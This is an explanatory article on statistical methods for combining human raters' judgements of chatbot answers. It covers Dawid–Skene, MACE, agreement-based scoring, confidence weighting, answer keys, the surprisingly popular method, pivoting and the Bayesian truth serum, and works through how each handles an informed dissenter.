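| Pairs | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4–6 | A | A | A | B | A |
| 7–9 | A | A | A | A | B |
| 10 | B | B | A | A | A |

1. Guess the labels. By majority vote, A is better in all ten pairs.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate against those guesses. Ana and Ben match nine of the ten, while Cal, Dee and Eva match seven each. Ten pairs are too few to prove anyone infallible, so add one imaginary right vote and one imaginary wrong vote to each record. Ana and Ben then have ten right to two wrong, or 5 to 1. The other three have eight to four, or 2 to 1.
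3. Reweight the votes. If the raters judge independently, their ratios multiply. On pair 10, B gets 5 × 5 = 25 and A gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so B is now ahead by about 3 to 1. On every other pair, A leads by 50 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each new label in proportion to its probability. B's lead on pair 10 grows to about 17 to 1 in the next round and settles at about 36 to 1.

On pair 10, the judgement of the two dissenters prevails over that of the majority of three. That is reasonable if the raters err independently, because Cal, Dee and Eva each disagreed with everyone else on three other pairs, so their agreement on pair 10 could easily be three mistakes that happened to coincide.

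This version gives each rater a single error rate and treats both labels as equally common. The full model also estimates how common each label is and how often each rater gives each label for each true label, so it can distinguish a rater who misses dangerous doses from one who calls safe doses dangerous. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) notes that the classical procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this with something like the imaginary votes above. By default, it starts each rater with the equivalent of about eight ratings, 60% of them right.

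The first guess can matter too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that the procedure's performance is hard to guarantee because the function it maximises is not convex. They add a separate first stage to improve performance.

The method is still in use. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of short videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it to produce the "ground truth" for each video. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge the labels of two language models, with starting values set from 400 human labels.

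### What MACE adds

Some paid raters click through a batch without reading it. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model to find them. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that on each item a rater either tries, and gives the correct label, or "spams", following a personal habit that ignores the item, such as always choosing the first option or picking at random. The model uses only the votes to estimate each rater's habit and how often that rater tries. The second estimate serves as a trust score.

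Hovy and colleagues checked the scores on three language tasks for which experts had also supplied labels. Trust scores from the best version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for plain agreement with other raters. The gain in label accuracy was smaller. MACE got 93% of labels right on one task, against 90% for majority vote, and 94% against 93% on another, while both got 99% on the third. In simulations with many spammers, MACE also recovered the correct labels with fewer good raters than majority vote did.

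MACE keeps every rater and adjusts their weight. Hovy and colleagues warn against the cruder practice of removing the raters who agree least with the rest. Removing the biggest outlier always raises agreement among those who remain, regardless of how good the outlier's work is. The agreement scores also provide no stopping point, so removal could continue until only one rater is left.

Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that a rater who tries is always right. The assumption keeps the model simple but penalises dissenters. Once the model assigns a label to an item, it can only treat a different vote as spam, whether that vote was a considered objection to a dangerous dose or a random click.

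### How a shared distortion becomes the truth

Suppose five raters compare ten pairs of medical answers. In six pairs, the longer answer is better. In the other four, the longer answer recommends a dangerous dose. Four of the raters always choose the longer answer, so they are right on six pairs. The fifth, who used to work in a pharmacy, is right on all ten.

The Dawid–Skene procedure starts from the majority's labels, which favour the longer answer in all ten pairs. The four other raters match those labels every time, and the pharmacy worker matches six of ten. Adding the imaginary votes gives each of the four 11 right and 1 wrong, and gives her 7 right and 5 wrong. On each disputed pair, the odds in favour of the dangerous answer are then 11⁴ to 1.4, or more than 10,000 to 1. Further rounds change almost nothing, and the procedure estimates the accuracy of the pharmacy worker, who is the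 best rater, at 58% and that of the other four at 92%.

Estimating separate error rates for each label would not help, because the majority's labels would still be the standard. The method fails because it multiplies the four votes as if they were independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls conditional independence the model's key assumption, and says that the model simplifies reality but has proved very useful. Mathematically, the "true label" is only a hidden grouping of the items that makes the raters' votes independent within each group. If length explains the votes better than quality does, the procedure will group the pairs by length and report the result as quality.

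MACE can handle one kind of shared distortion. If many raters always click the first answer, their votes do not vary with the items, and the model can treat them as spam. But raters who judge by length choose the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, and their votes tend to match. A model that uses only the votes would tend to mistake this shared bias for skill.

Another extension of Dawid–Skene, GLAD, allows for difficult items. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents it, the chance that a rater labels an item correctly is

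1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. If β is 0, everyone is guessing. If β is negative, every rater with positive ability is right less than half the time, and the ablest do worst. The formula therefore has no place for a rater who is good in general and also right on the items that mislead the others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid–Skene over majority voting when raters have different error patterns, and a shared distortion gives them the same one.

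Votes alone cannot even establish that raters are better than chance. With two labels, if you swap all the true labels in any solution and replace each rater's accuracy p with 1 − p, the observed votes are exactly as probable as before. Software chooses between the two solutions by assuming that raters are usually right, as Pullin and colleagues' default does. This assumption is sensible for most datasets but not for the four disputed pairs.

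### The condition under which agreement tracks skill

A short formula shows what agreement measures. A question has two possible answers, and two raters judge it independently once the truth is fixed. Rater i is right with probability p, and another rater is right with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

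A more accurate rater agrees with the others more often when 2q − 1 is positive (q above 0.5) and less often when it is negative (q below 0.5). When q is exactly 0.5, the rate of agreement is 50% whatever the rater's skill.

| Rater's accuracy (p) | Agreement if q = 0.6 | Agreement if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 42% |

Even when q, the other raters' accuracy, is above 0.5, a rater with 90% accuracy can agree with them only eight percentage points more often than a coin-flipper does. The gap almost disappears as q gets closer to 0.5. If the others are right 52.4% of the time, as the men who judged headlines about gender were, a rater who was always right would agree with them only 2.4 points more often than one who guessed.

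Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, extend the formula to a pool of N raters, each compared with all the others. The difference in expected agreement between raters j and i is

(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2q − 1)

where q is now the average accuracy of the pool without those two. The middle factor is there because the agreement between i and j counts equally for both. In a pool of five, it shrinks the gap by a quarter. As long as q stays above 0.5 whichever two raters are left out, ranking raters by expected agreement also ranks them by accuracy.

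### Evidence from doctors, forecasters and students

Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four existing datasets with known correct answers. They calculated how often each person agreed with the others on average, then compared that with the person's accuracy.

| Task | People and cases | Source of the correct answer | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
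| Breast cancer diagnosis | 101 radiologists, 155 mammograms | Follow-up for up to two years | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer diagnosis | 40 dermatologists, 108 images | Tissue examination | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasting | 90 forecasters, 94 events | What happened | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 students, 1,000 pairs | Census | 0.84 |

For the two medical tasks, the researchers averaged accuracy on patients with cancer and accuracy on patients without it, so that nobody could score well by always giving the more common diagnosis. They selected people by how much they agreed with others on some cases, then measured their accuracy on different cases. Around 20 to 30 decisions were enough to select a group that performed clearly better than average. People who did well made similar decisions, while those who did badly made different mistakes from one another.

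These results are strong evidence for scoring by agreement when the average person is well above chance, as in all four datasets. The decisions in those datasets were moderately correlated, so the method does not need perfect independence. To see how much correlation the method can withstand, Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups of ten, drawn from populations with many different spreads of accuracy. They made one member an "opinion leader" and rearranged the other members' right and wrong answers to match the leader's to varying degrees, without changing how many each got right. Correlation weakened the link between agreement and accuracy. But when average accuracy exceeded 0.5, the link stayed positive except when the highest correlation was combined with very few decisions.

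However, the simulations leave out the informed dissenter, because they assume that correlations do not differ systematically between subgroups of people or kinds of case. Kurvers and colleagues say that the result can fail when correlations do differ in this way. The pharmacy worker belongs to such a subgroup, because length sways the other four raters but not her. The real datasets gave no sign of such differences, but they did show the likely consequence, since agreement went with accuracy on "kind" cases, where most people were right, but not on "wicked" cases, where most were wrong. The method did not identify the people who solved the wicked cases. For such cases, Kurvers and colleagues point to research in which people predict one another's answers.

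### What a good average can hide

A dataset can satisfy the condition on average and still contain a class of items on which q is below 0.5. Suppose 80% of a dataset consists of ordinary pairs, on which raters are right 80% of the time, and the other 20% consists of misleading pairs, on which they are right only 25% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 69%, which is above chance. One informed rater is as accurate as the others on ordinary pairs but is right on 75% of the misleading ones, so her overall accuracy is 79%.

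On ordinary pairs, she agrees with the other raters 68% of the time, as often as they agree with one another. On misleading pairs, she agrees with them 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% among themselves. Over the whole dataset, her agreement score is about 62% and an ordinary rater's is about 67%, so she ranks last even though she is the most accurate rater in the pool.

The formula gives the opposite result when applied to the overall averages, with 61% agreement for her and 57% for an ordinary rater. This is wrong because the formula only holds when raters' errors are independent, and the ordinary raters' errors cluster on the misleading pairs. If she were also more accurate than them on ordinary pairs, at 90%, her overall accuracy would be 87% against their 69%, but her agreement score would only equal theirs.

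Agreement with other raters is a fair test of a particular rater only if the others are usually right about each kind of item on which that rater tends to dissent. A developer who reports only that raters are "usually right" has not shown this. For the same reason, a procedure can improve the labels overall, as MACE did for Hovy and colleagues, while making them worse on the small class of items where dissent matters most.

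### Confidence follows the crowd

Developers could instead ask raters how sure they are and give the confident ones more weight. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested a rule of this kind. Participants worked alone, answering questions with two options and stating their confidence. Koriat then paired them for analysis and, for each item, took the more confident member's answer. In a task where participants had to spot which of two displays contained a shape that differed from the rest, this rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

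He then applied the rule to earlier experiments in which people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. These experiments deliberately included many items that most people got wrong. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was correct 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was correct only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident answer.

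Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same clues when they answer a question, and feel confident when the clues that come to mind support the same answer. Most clues favour the popular answer, so people who choose it tend to be more confident, even if they don't know what anyone else chose. When two people disagree, the more confident one is therefore more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, where the popular answer is wrong.

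If length and fluent explanation are the clues that come to most raters' minds, the four who chose the painkiller answer with a dose may well be surer than the fifth. Weighting votes by confidence would then give length and fluency even more influence. The pharmacy worker might be an exception, since she has learned something most raters don't know and could be very sure of it. Koriat's averages do not rule that out. But her confidence alone would not distinguish her from a rater thoroughly convinced by a long answer.

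### Testing raters on items with known answers

The main remedy is to mix in items that have reference answers and score raters on how often they get those items right, instead of on how often they agree with other raters. Pullin and colleagues describe the calculation for when the true labels are known. Suppose a rater marks 12 of 15 dangerous doses as dangerous. With their default of eight imaginary ratings at 60% accuracy, her estimated rate of catching dangerous doses is (4.8 + 12) / (8 + 15), or 73%. The imaginary ratings affect the estimate less as real ratings accumulate.

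The models can also use known answers. Hovy and colleagues let users of MACE set the labels of some items to the known answers, so that for those items the model only adjusts its estimate of each rater's reliability. Accuracy improved as they supplied more known answers, and MACE made better use of a small number than majority voting did.

The number of test items a developer needs depends on what they want to find out. On about 95% of 20-item tests, a rater who is right 80% of the time will score between about 62% and 98%. With 100 items, that range narrows to between 72% and 88%. A developer would need to test each rater on about 290 items to have an 80% chance of telling this rater from one who is right 70% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. The 20 to 30 decisions Kurvers and colleagues used were enough to pick a better-than-average group, but not to rank two similar people.

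A test needs far fewer items if they are well chosen. In the invented dataset above, the informed rater and the ordinary raters are equally accurate on ordinary pairs, so no number of those pairs would tell them apart. On misleading pairs, the informed rater is right 75% of the time and the ordinary raters 25%. A test of ten misleading pairs with a pass mark of six would pass the informed rater 92% of the time and an ordinary rater 2% of the time. But if only five raters in a hundred were informed, between a quarter and a third of those who passed would still be ordinary raters.

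Easy test items therefore catch spammers but are little help in identifying informed raters. They are also tempting to use, because an answer key is easiest to write when the answers are least disputed.

A test from another domain can mislead as well. A rater who scores 95% on grammar may know nothing about blood thinners, and the pharmacy worker may be poor at grammar. Her record should count for the kind of item she earned it on. Suppose the developers obtain reference answers for nine of the ten medical pairs, leaving one in dispute. Each of the four ordinary raters got six of the nine right and three wrong, and the pharmacy worker got all nine right. With the imaginary votes added, the vote on the disputed pair is nearly tied, with a combined weight of (7/4)⁴, or 9.4, for the four who chose the longer answer and 10 for her.

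The result changes if the developers use only the three pairs on which the longer answer proved dangerous. The dissenter got all three right and the four ordinary raters got all three wrong, so her vote favours the shorter answer by 4 to 1, and each of their votes now counts against the answer it supports by the same ratio. Even if their four votes count as one, because they share a cause, the odds are 16 to 1 for the shorter answer. Grouping the pairs this way reveals the dissenter's knowledge, but three items are a slim basis for such odds, and the developers must have a reason for the grouping before they see who was right.

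Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) show in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* that counting a vote against the answer it supports can be useful. Their algorithm repeatedly acts on a group's advice, observes the outcome and adjusts how it uses each expert. It can handle biased experts as long as their advice is correlated with the outcome, positively or negatively, and it can benefit from experts who do worse than chance. An agreement score cannot do this, because those experts can't be identified without outcomes.

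The worst failure occurs when the people who write the answer key share the raters' bias. In the invented dataset, suppose the key gives the wrong answer to every misleading pair because its writers were also impressed by length. The informed rater's measured accuracy then falls from its true value of 79% to 69%, while the ordinary raters' rises from 69% to 79%. A developer who drops everyone below 75% would keep all the ordinary raters and lose the only one who could have exposed the faulty key.

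The safest answer keys are based on outcomes that raters' impressions cannot change, such as the tissue samples and cancer follow-ups in Kurvers and colleagues' medical data. Such outcomes can take years to obtain, and many chatbot answers will never have one. A developer then has to rely on careful reviewers and check that the suspected cue does not influence them too.

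## What raters predict that others will say

Even without an answer key, developers can learn more from raters by asking each one to predict how the others will vote. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average. This may be the minority's answer, and finding it does not require knowing how well anyone did on other questions.

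### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who said no probably knew that. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Everyone knows that 20 people in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that two in three would vote yes if it were not. Nobody knows for certain whether it is. Based on what everyone knows about the city, the odds are 7 to 5 in favour of yes, but each person also has a private piece of evidence, which decides their vote. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, two thirds vote yes.

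1. By Bayes' rule, a yes-voter is 2/3 confident in yes, and a no-voter is 5/6 confident in no.
2. Each person forecasts the yes vote by averaging the two possible shares, weighted by how likely they think each is. A yes-voter forecasts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. A no-voter forecasts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.
3. The average forecast is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%.
4. Only 67% vote yes, which is less than the forecast. "No" gets 33% of the votes against a forecast of 19%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

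Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital usually also knows that Philadelphia is famous, so she can see why others will get the question wrong. A yes-voter knows only that Philadelphia is famous and has little reason to expect much dissent. Both groups therefore predict a large yes vote, but the better-informed group votes no, which makes the actual yes vote smaller than predicted. In a 2017 news article on the website of MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Prelec summed up the argument roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

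In the painkiller case, the four raters who chose A might each expect 95% of raters to choose it. The pharmacy worker, who has noticed that long answers usually win, might expect 85%. The average forecast for A is then 93%, but only 80% chose it, so the method selects B.

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one that asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They chose the numbers in their models of the two questions so that the votes and the voters' confidence would be the same for both.

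| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Odds from common knowledge | 7 to 5 for yes | 2 to 1 for no |
| Share voting yes if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes-voters' confidence in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No-voters' confidence in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes-voters' forecast of the yes vote | 6/7 | 1/2 |
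| No-voters' forecast of the yes vote | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average forecast of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |

An analyst who sees only votes and confidence has the same data for both questions. Any rule based on those data must give the same answer to both and so get one wrong. The raters' forecasts make it possible to distinguish the two, because the yes vote is lower than they predicted for Philadelphia and higher than they predicted for Columbia.

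The researchers also prove a general version. Given any set of votes and confidence levels from ideal reasoners, they can choose any answer and construct a model in which it is correct. Votes and confidence alone therefore cannot establish which answer is right, even if everyone judges their own confidence perfectly. This limitation is separate from the one in Koriat's experiments, which showed that confidence often follows the popular answer.

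### What the guarantee assumes

Prelec and colleagues prove that the surprisingly popular answer to a two-option question is always correct under certain assumptions. They assume infinitely many respondents who all reason by Bayes' rule, start from the same odds and vote honestly. They also assume that respondents know how common each piece of private evidence would be under each answer, that this evidence is conditionally independent, and that at least some respondents vote for the wrong answer.

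In the proof, people vote for an answer when their evidence makes it more probable, and such evidence is more common when the answer is correct. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were wrong. Each person forecasts an average of these two shares, weighted by how probable they think it is that the answer is correct or wrong. The forecast therefore can't exceed the actual share, and it is lower for anyone with any doubt, so people on average underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

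This proof requires only private evidence to be conditionally independent, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires the votes themselves to be. The model puts shared evidence into the starting odds and assumes that everyone knows everyone else has it. That assumption fits the fame of Philadelphia, but it fits a length cue only if raters know that length sways people. Raters who don't know this can't allow for it in their forecasts, so the proof doesn't cover them.

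With more than two options, several answers can beat their forecasts at once, so the researchers use a different score. They multiply an answer's share of the votes by a sum of ratios, one for each possible answer. Each ratio divides the first group's forecast for the second group's answer by the second group's forecast for the first group's answer. Although they introduce the score for longer lists, the Philadelphia numbers show how it works:

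No: 1/3 × (1 + (5/7)/(1/7)) = 2.0

Yes: 2/3 × (1 + (1/7)/(5/7)) = 0.8

The score for "no" is 2.5 times the score for "yes". No-voters gave the correct answer a probability of 5/6 and yes-voters gave it 1/3, which is also a ratio of 2.5. The calculation therefore measures how much better informed the dissenters are without using the correct answer. Selecting the right answer also requires the assumption that each answer's supporters consider it more probable than other raters do.

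### Tests on capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, counting an item again when a different group judged it.

| Task | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | Separate groups of 51, 32 and 33, mostly students | 50 for each group |
| Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
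| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 graduate students and 20 art professionals | 90 for each group |

Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 items for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

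The choice of questions gave the method many majority errors to correct. Each question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which is often a tempting wrong answer. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers used pilot surveys to select 80 statements, including 39 that the pilot majority had got wrong. A developer whose raters are usually right has less reason to expect error reductions as large.

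The general-knowledge result also shows how much the method depends on informative forecasts. On 81% of those statements, the average forecast was a split between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. If everyone forecasts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority answer.

The skin-lesion study is the closest of these tests to data labelling. The dermatologists judged images of lesions that other doctors had already biopsied, so the researchers had reference answers. The surprisingly popular method agreed with the biopsies better than the other methods did, as measured by Cohen's kappa. But the test was small, with 25 dermatologists judging 80 images, and they had ten years' experience on average, unlike many of the people who compare chatbot answers.

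### Counting a shared belief once

Art professionals and students both judged too many expensive works to be cheap. Someone who doesn't recognise a painting may reasonably choose the lower category because they know that few paintings sell for more than $30,000. But when everyone does this, the vote counts the same background belief once for each person.

In a hypothetical example, three professionals know that only one painting in five is expensive, so they start with odds of 4 to 1 against. Each then notices a different feature of a painting that favours a high price by 2 to 1. That leaves each with odds of 2 to 1 against, so all three vote "cheap". If they pooled their evidence, they would count the starting odds once and each observation once, giving 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 that the painting is expensive.

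In the study by Prelec and colleagues, an average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 artwork as expensive, but a majority of the professionals recognised one only about 10% of the time. People expected few votes for "expensive", so a modest number could exceed the forecast. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias towards low prices.

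A panel of raters could face the same problem if they all know that long answers are usually better. Each may notice a small sign that a particular long answer is wrong, yet still vote for it on balance. If the short answer got only a few votes, but more than the raters had predicted, those votes would be stronger evidence for it than their number suggests.

### Correcting an average

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduced "pivoting", which applies the idea to numerical estimates. Each person gives their own estimate and a forecast of the average estimate that others will give. Someone with only shared information has no reason to give two different numbers. Someone with private information uses it fully in their own estimate but expects others to have less of it, so their forecast stays closer to what everyone knows. The difference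 between the average estimate and the average forecast therefore shows whether private information is raising or lowering people's estimates.

The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average estimate by the size of that gap:

corrected estimate = f + (f − g)

Suppose a large group estimates the calories in a meal that contains 800. Everyone shares an impression that suggests 400. Half of the group also have private information, which is accurate on average, and give it 80% of the weight in their own estimates. The average estimate is then 560, and the average forecast of what others will say is 464. Minimal pivoting adds the difference between the two, 96, to the average estimate. The result is 656, which is closer to the truth but still too low.

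A full correction would divide the gap by the product of the proportion of people with private information and the weight they give it. Here, that is 96/(0.5 × 0.8) = 240, which brings the estimate to exactly 800. Developers would rarely know the proportion or the weight, and underestimating either could make them overcorrect badly. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding twice the gap, which would give 752 calories. He proves that in a large crowd fitting Palley and Soll's model, two is the largest fixed multiple that can't have a higher expected squared error than the plain average.

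Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. His version beat the plain average in all of them, reducing the typical error by about 9% for calories but by under 1% for an early round of a basketball tournament. In experiments with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped less when the true chance of heads was close to 0 or 1. A related method, in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, uses people's forecasts to estimate the belief they all started with, then moves the average probability away from it.

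### Weighting people by their forecasts

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) proposes weighting each person in proportion to the difference between the probability they give that a statement is true and the average probability they predict others will give. In the paper's model, this difference reflects how far private information moved the person from the shared starting point, so someone with no private information gets no weight.

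The researchers tested the method on 500 school science statements, with 459 participants judging 100 statements each. They pushed the final probabilities further from 50%, because averages tend to be too close to it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average and 3.4 points higher than minimal pivoting, with both adjusted in the same way. It scored highest at every level of difficulty except the easiest, where most people probably knew enough already.

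In the painkiller case, suppose the dissenter gives A a 10% chance of being better and expects the others to give it 80% on average. Each of the other four gives A 80% and expects an average of 85%. The dissenter's gap is 70 points and theirs are 5 points each, so she gets 78% of the weight. The simple average gives A a 66% chance, but the weighted average gives it only 26%. That large shift rests on one person's answers to two questions, and it would be the same if her information came from an outdated handbook.

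The original surprisingly popular method does not always give better-informed people more influence. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) address this in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* with a version that also uses confidence. In their model, this version always gives more weight to people with more informative private evidence. It outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems, and people who had done better on similar problems contributed more to its decisions.

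In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) choose the answer whose supporters, on average, best forecast what the whole group thinks. In their example, six people give a statement an average probability of 60%. The four who think it is true forecast 75% on average, and the two who think it is false forecast 55%, which is closer to 60%, so the rule selects "false". On 50 questions about state capitals, the rule made two errors.

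Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule works when people who are more often right also forecast others better, and they found this pattern in data on capitals and science statements. The pattern makes sense for people who know both the right answer and the common mistake, but it may not hold for specialists who have forgotten what beginners find confusing. For example, a pharmacist who recognizes a dangerous dose would forecast the vote badly if she expected every rater to spot it.

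### Sports and elections

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on events that had not yet happened. They registered their plans in advance. In the football and election studies, they used quizzes to identify the participants who knew most. For the basketball study, they recruited mainly from online forums for fans and gamblers, who knew far more about the sport than ordinary students did.

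| Group and events | Majority vote | Votes weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Top quiz scorers, same games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| All participants, 110 election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Top quiz scorers, same races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball followers, 465 games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

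The method did best among the more knowledgeable groups, but its advantage over majority vote was only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games (ties count as half). Among people who merely rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about politics, it did worse than majority vote (71.8% against 77.3%). Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems right for differences this small.

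These results are consistent with the larger gains on state capitals, because some respondents knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, whereas nobody knew who would win a football game. A modest advantage is also hard to detect. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents each, and the method did statistically significantly better than majority vote in only 392. It never did significantly worse, but real people forecast less accurately than ideal respondents.

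Based on the tests, developers have the most reason to try the method on questions where some raters probably know the answer and can anticipate the common mistake. These conditions may hold when raters judge whether a dose is dangerous, but probably not when they guess which tone an unknown user would like.

### How the method fails

No method of combining votes can supply evidence that no rater has. If a drug interaction came to light only last week and none of the raters has heard of it, their votes and predictions would be the same as if the interaction did not exist. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method selects the best answer given the evidence respondents have. They suggest making this explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

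The method can also select a false belief. Suppose 10% of raters believe a false rumour about a medicine and forecast that 95% of raters will reject it. The other 90% have barely heard of the rumour, reject it, and forecast that 97% will do the same. On average, raters forecast that 3.2% will believe the rumour. Because 10% actually do, the belief is more common than forecast, and the method selects the rumour as correct.

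Ideal respondents would avoid this error because they would know how common the rumour was likely to be, whether or not it was true. They would expect it to get about 10% of the votes, so getting 10% would not make it surprisingly popular. Real raters may have little idea how many people hold an unusual belief. A developer who has only votes and forecasts can't distinguish a small group with a false theory from a small group of pharmacists. On questions of taste, a surprisingly popular answer means only that more people share a preference than others expected.

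Small panels add random error. If 90% of all raters would choose A and everyone forecasts this correctly, a panel of five will still include at least one rater who chooses B about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). B's share is then at least 20% against a forecast of 10%, so the method selects B even though B is no more popular among all raters than forecast. With five raters, the method selects a lone dissenter's answer whenever the average forecast for the majority's answer is above 80%.

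Careless forecasts usually pull the result towards the majority. A rater who finds the second question too hard may enter 50% and move on. In the Philadelphia model, if just under half of both yes-voters and no-voters did this, the average forecast would drop below the actual yes vote of 67%, and the method would select "yes". Random forecasts have a similar effect on average, though in a small panel they can move the result either way.

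A rater who wants a particular answer to win can also lie about her forecast. Suppose four raters choose A and one chooses B. The four each expect 76% of raters to choose A, and the fifth honestly expects 70%. The average forecast is 74.8%, below the actual 80%, so the method selects A. If the fifth rater enters 100% instead, the average rises to 80.8% and B wins. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes respondents do not act strategically in this way, and proposes a voting procedure for people who might.

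### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec had published a payment scheme in 2004 that gives people a reason to report honestly even when nobody can check the answer. The "Bayesian truth serum" asks for the same answer and forecast as the surprisingly popular method. It then calculates a score with two parts:

score = ln(x/y) + α × (forecast score)

Here x is the share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for that answer. The first part is positive if the answer is more common than people forecast. The forecast score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and α sets its weight. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the scores add up to zero when α is 1.

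In the Philadelphia model, the first part of the score is 0.62 for a no-voter and −0.19 for a yes-voter. With α at 1, the forecast score subtracts 0.01 and 0.11 respectively. A yes-voter doesn't expect "no" to score well, because she thinks Philadelphia is probably the capital, in which case "no" would get fewer votes than people forecast. She expects the first part of her score to average about 0.01 if she answers "yes" and −0.55 if she switches to "no". She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, as long as the others are honest too.

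The scheme rewards raters for answering honestly, whether or not they are well informed. A rater who sincerely prefers an answer because it is long scores best by reporting that preference. The scheme also depends on raters not coordinating their answers or forecasts.

A simpler option is to pay only for accurate forecasts, which developers can check against the votes without knowing the right answer. In one study of state capitals, Prelec and colleagues paid a $15 bonus to each of the two people who forecast the votes best and to each of the two who gave the most accurate answers. The forecast bonus discourages careless and dishonest forecasts, although a rater who cares enough about the outcome might still give up $15 to influence it.

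*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) addresses the same problem for preference raters by using items whose answers the developer already knows. This rewards knowledge directly, but the truth serum doesn't require known answers, so developers could use it on the disputed pairs.

### From trivia to preference data

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have tested the surprisingly popular method or the truth serum with people who compare chatbot answers. The nearest recent work is *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, which uses the truth serum to train a language model not to tell users what they want to hear. It does not test whether human raters' predictions of each other's answers would improve preference labels.

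Developers can't run such a test on most existing datasets. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists what these datasets typically contain, and the list doesn't include forecasts. Many of the datasets also hold only one judgement per pair, which can't show whether an answer is more popular than expected. Developers would have to recruit several raters per pair and add a forecast question to the form. The extra work may be modest, since workers in the general-knowledge study took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence level and a forecast, but the statements they judged were much shorter than two chatbot answers.

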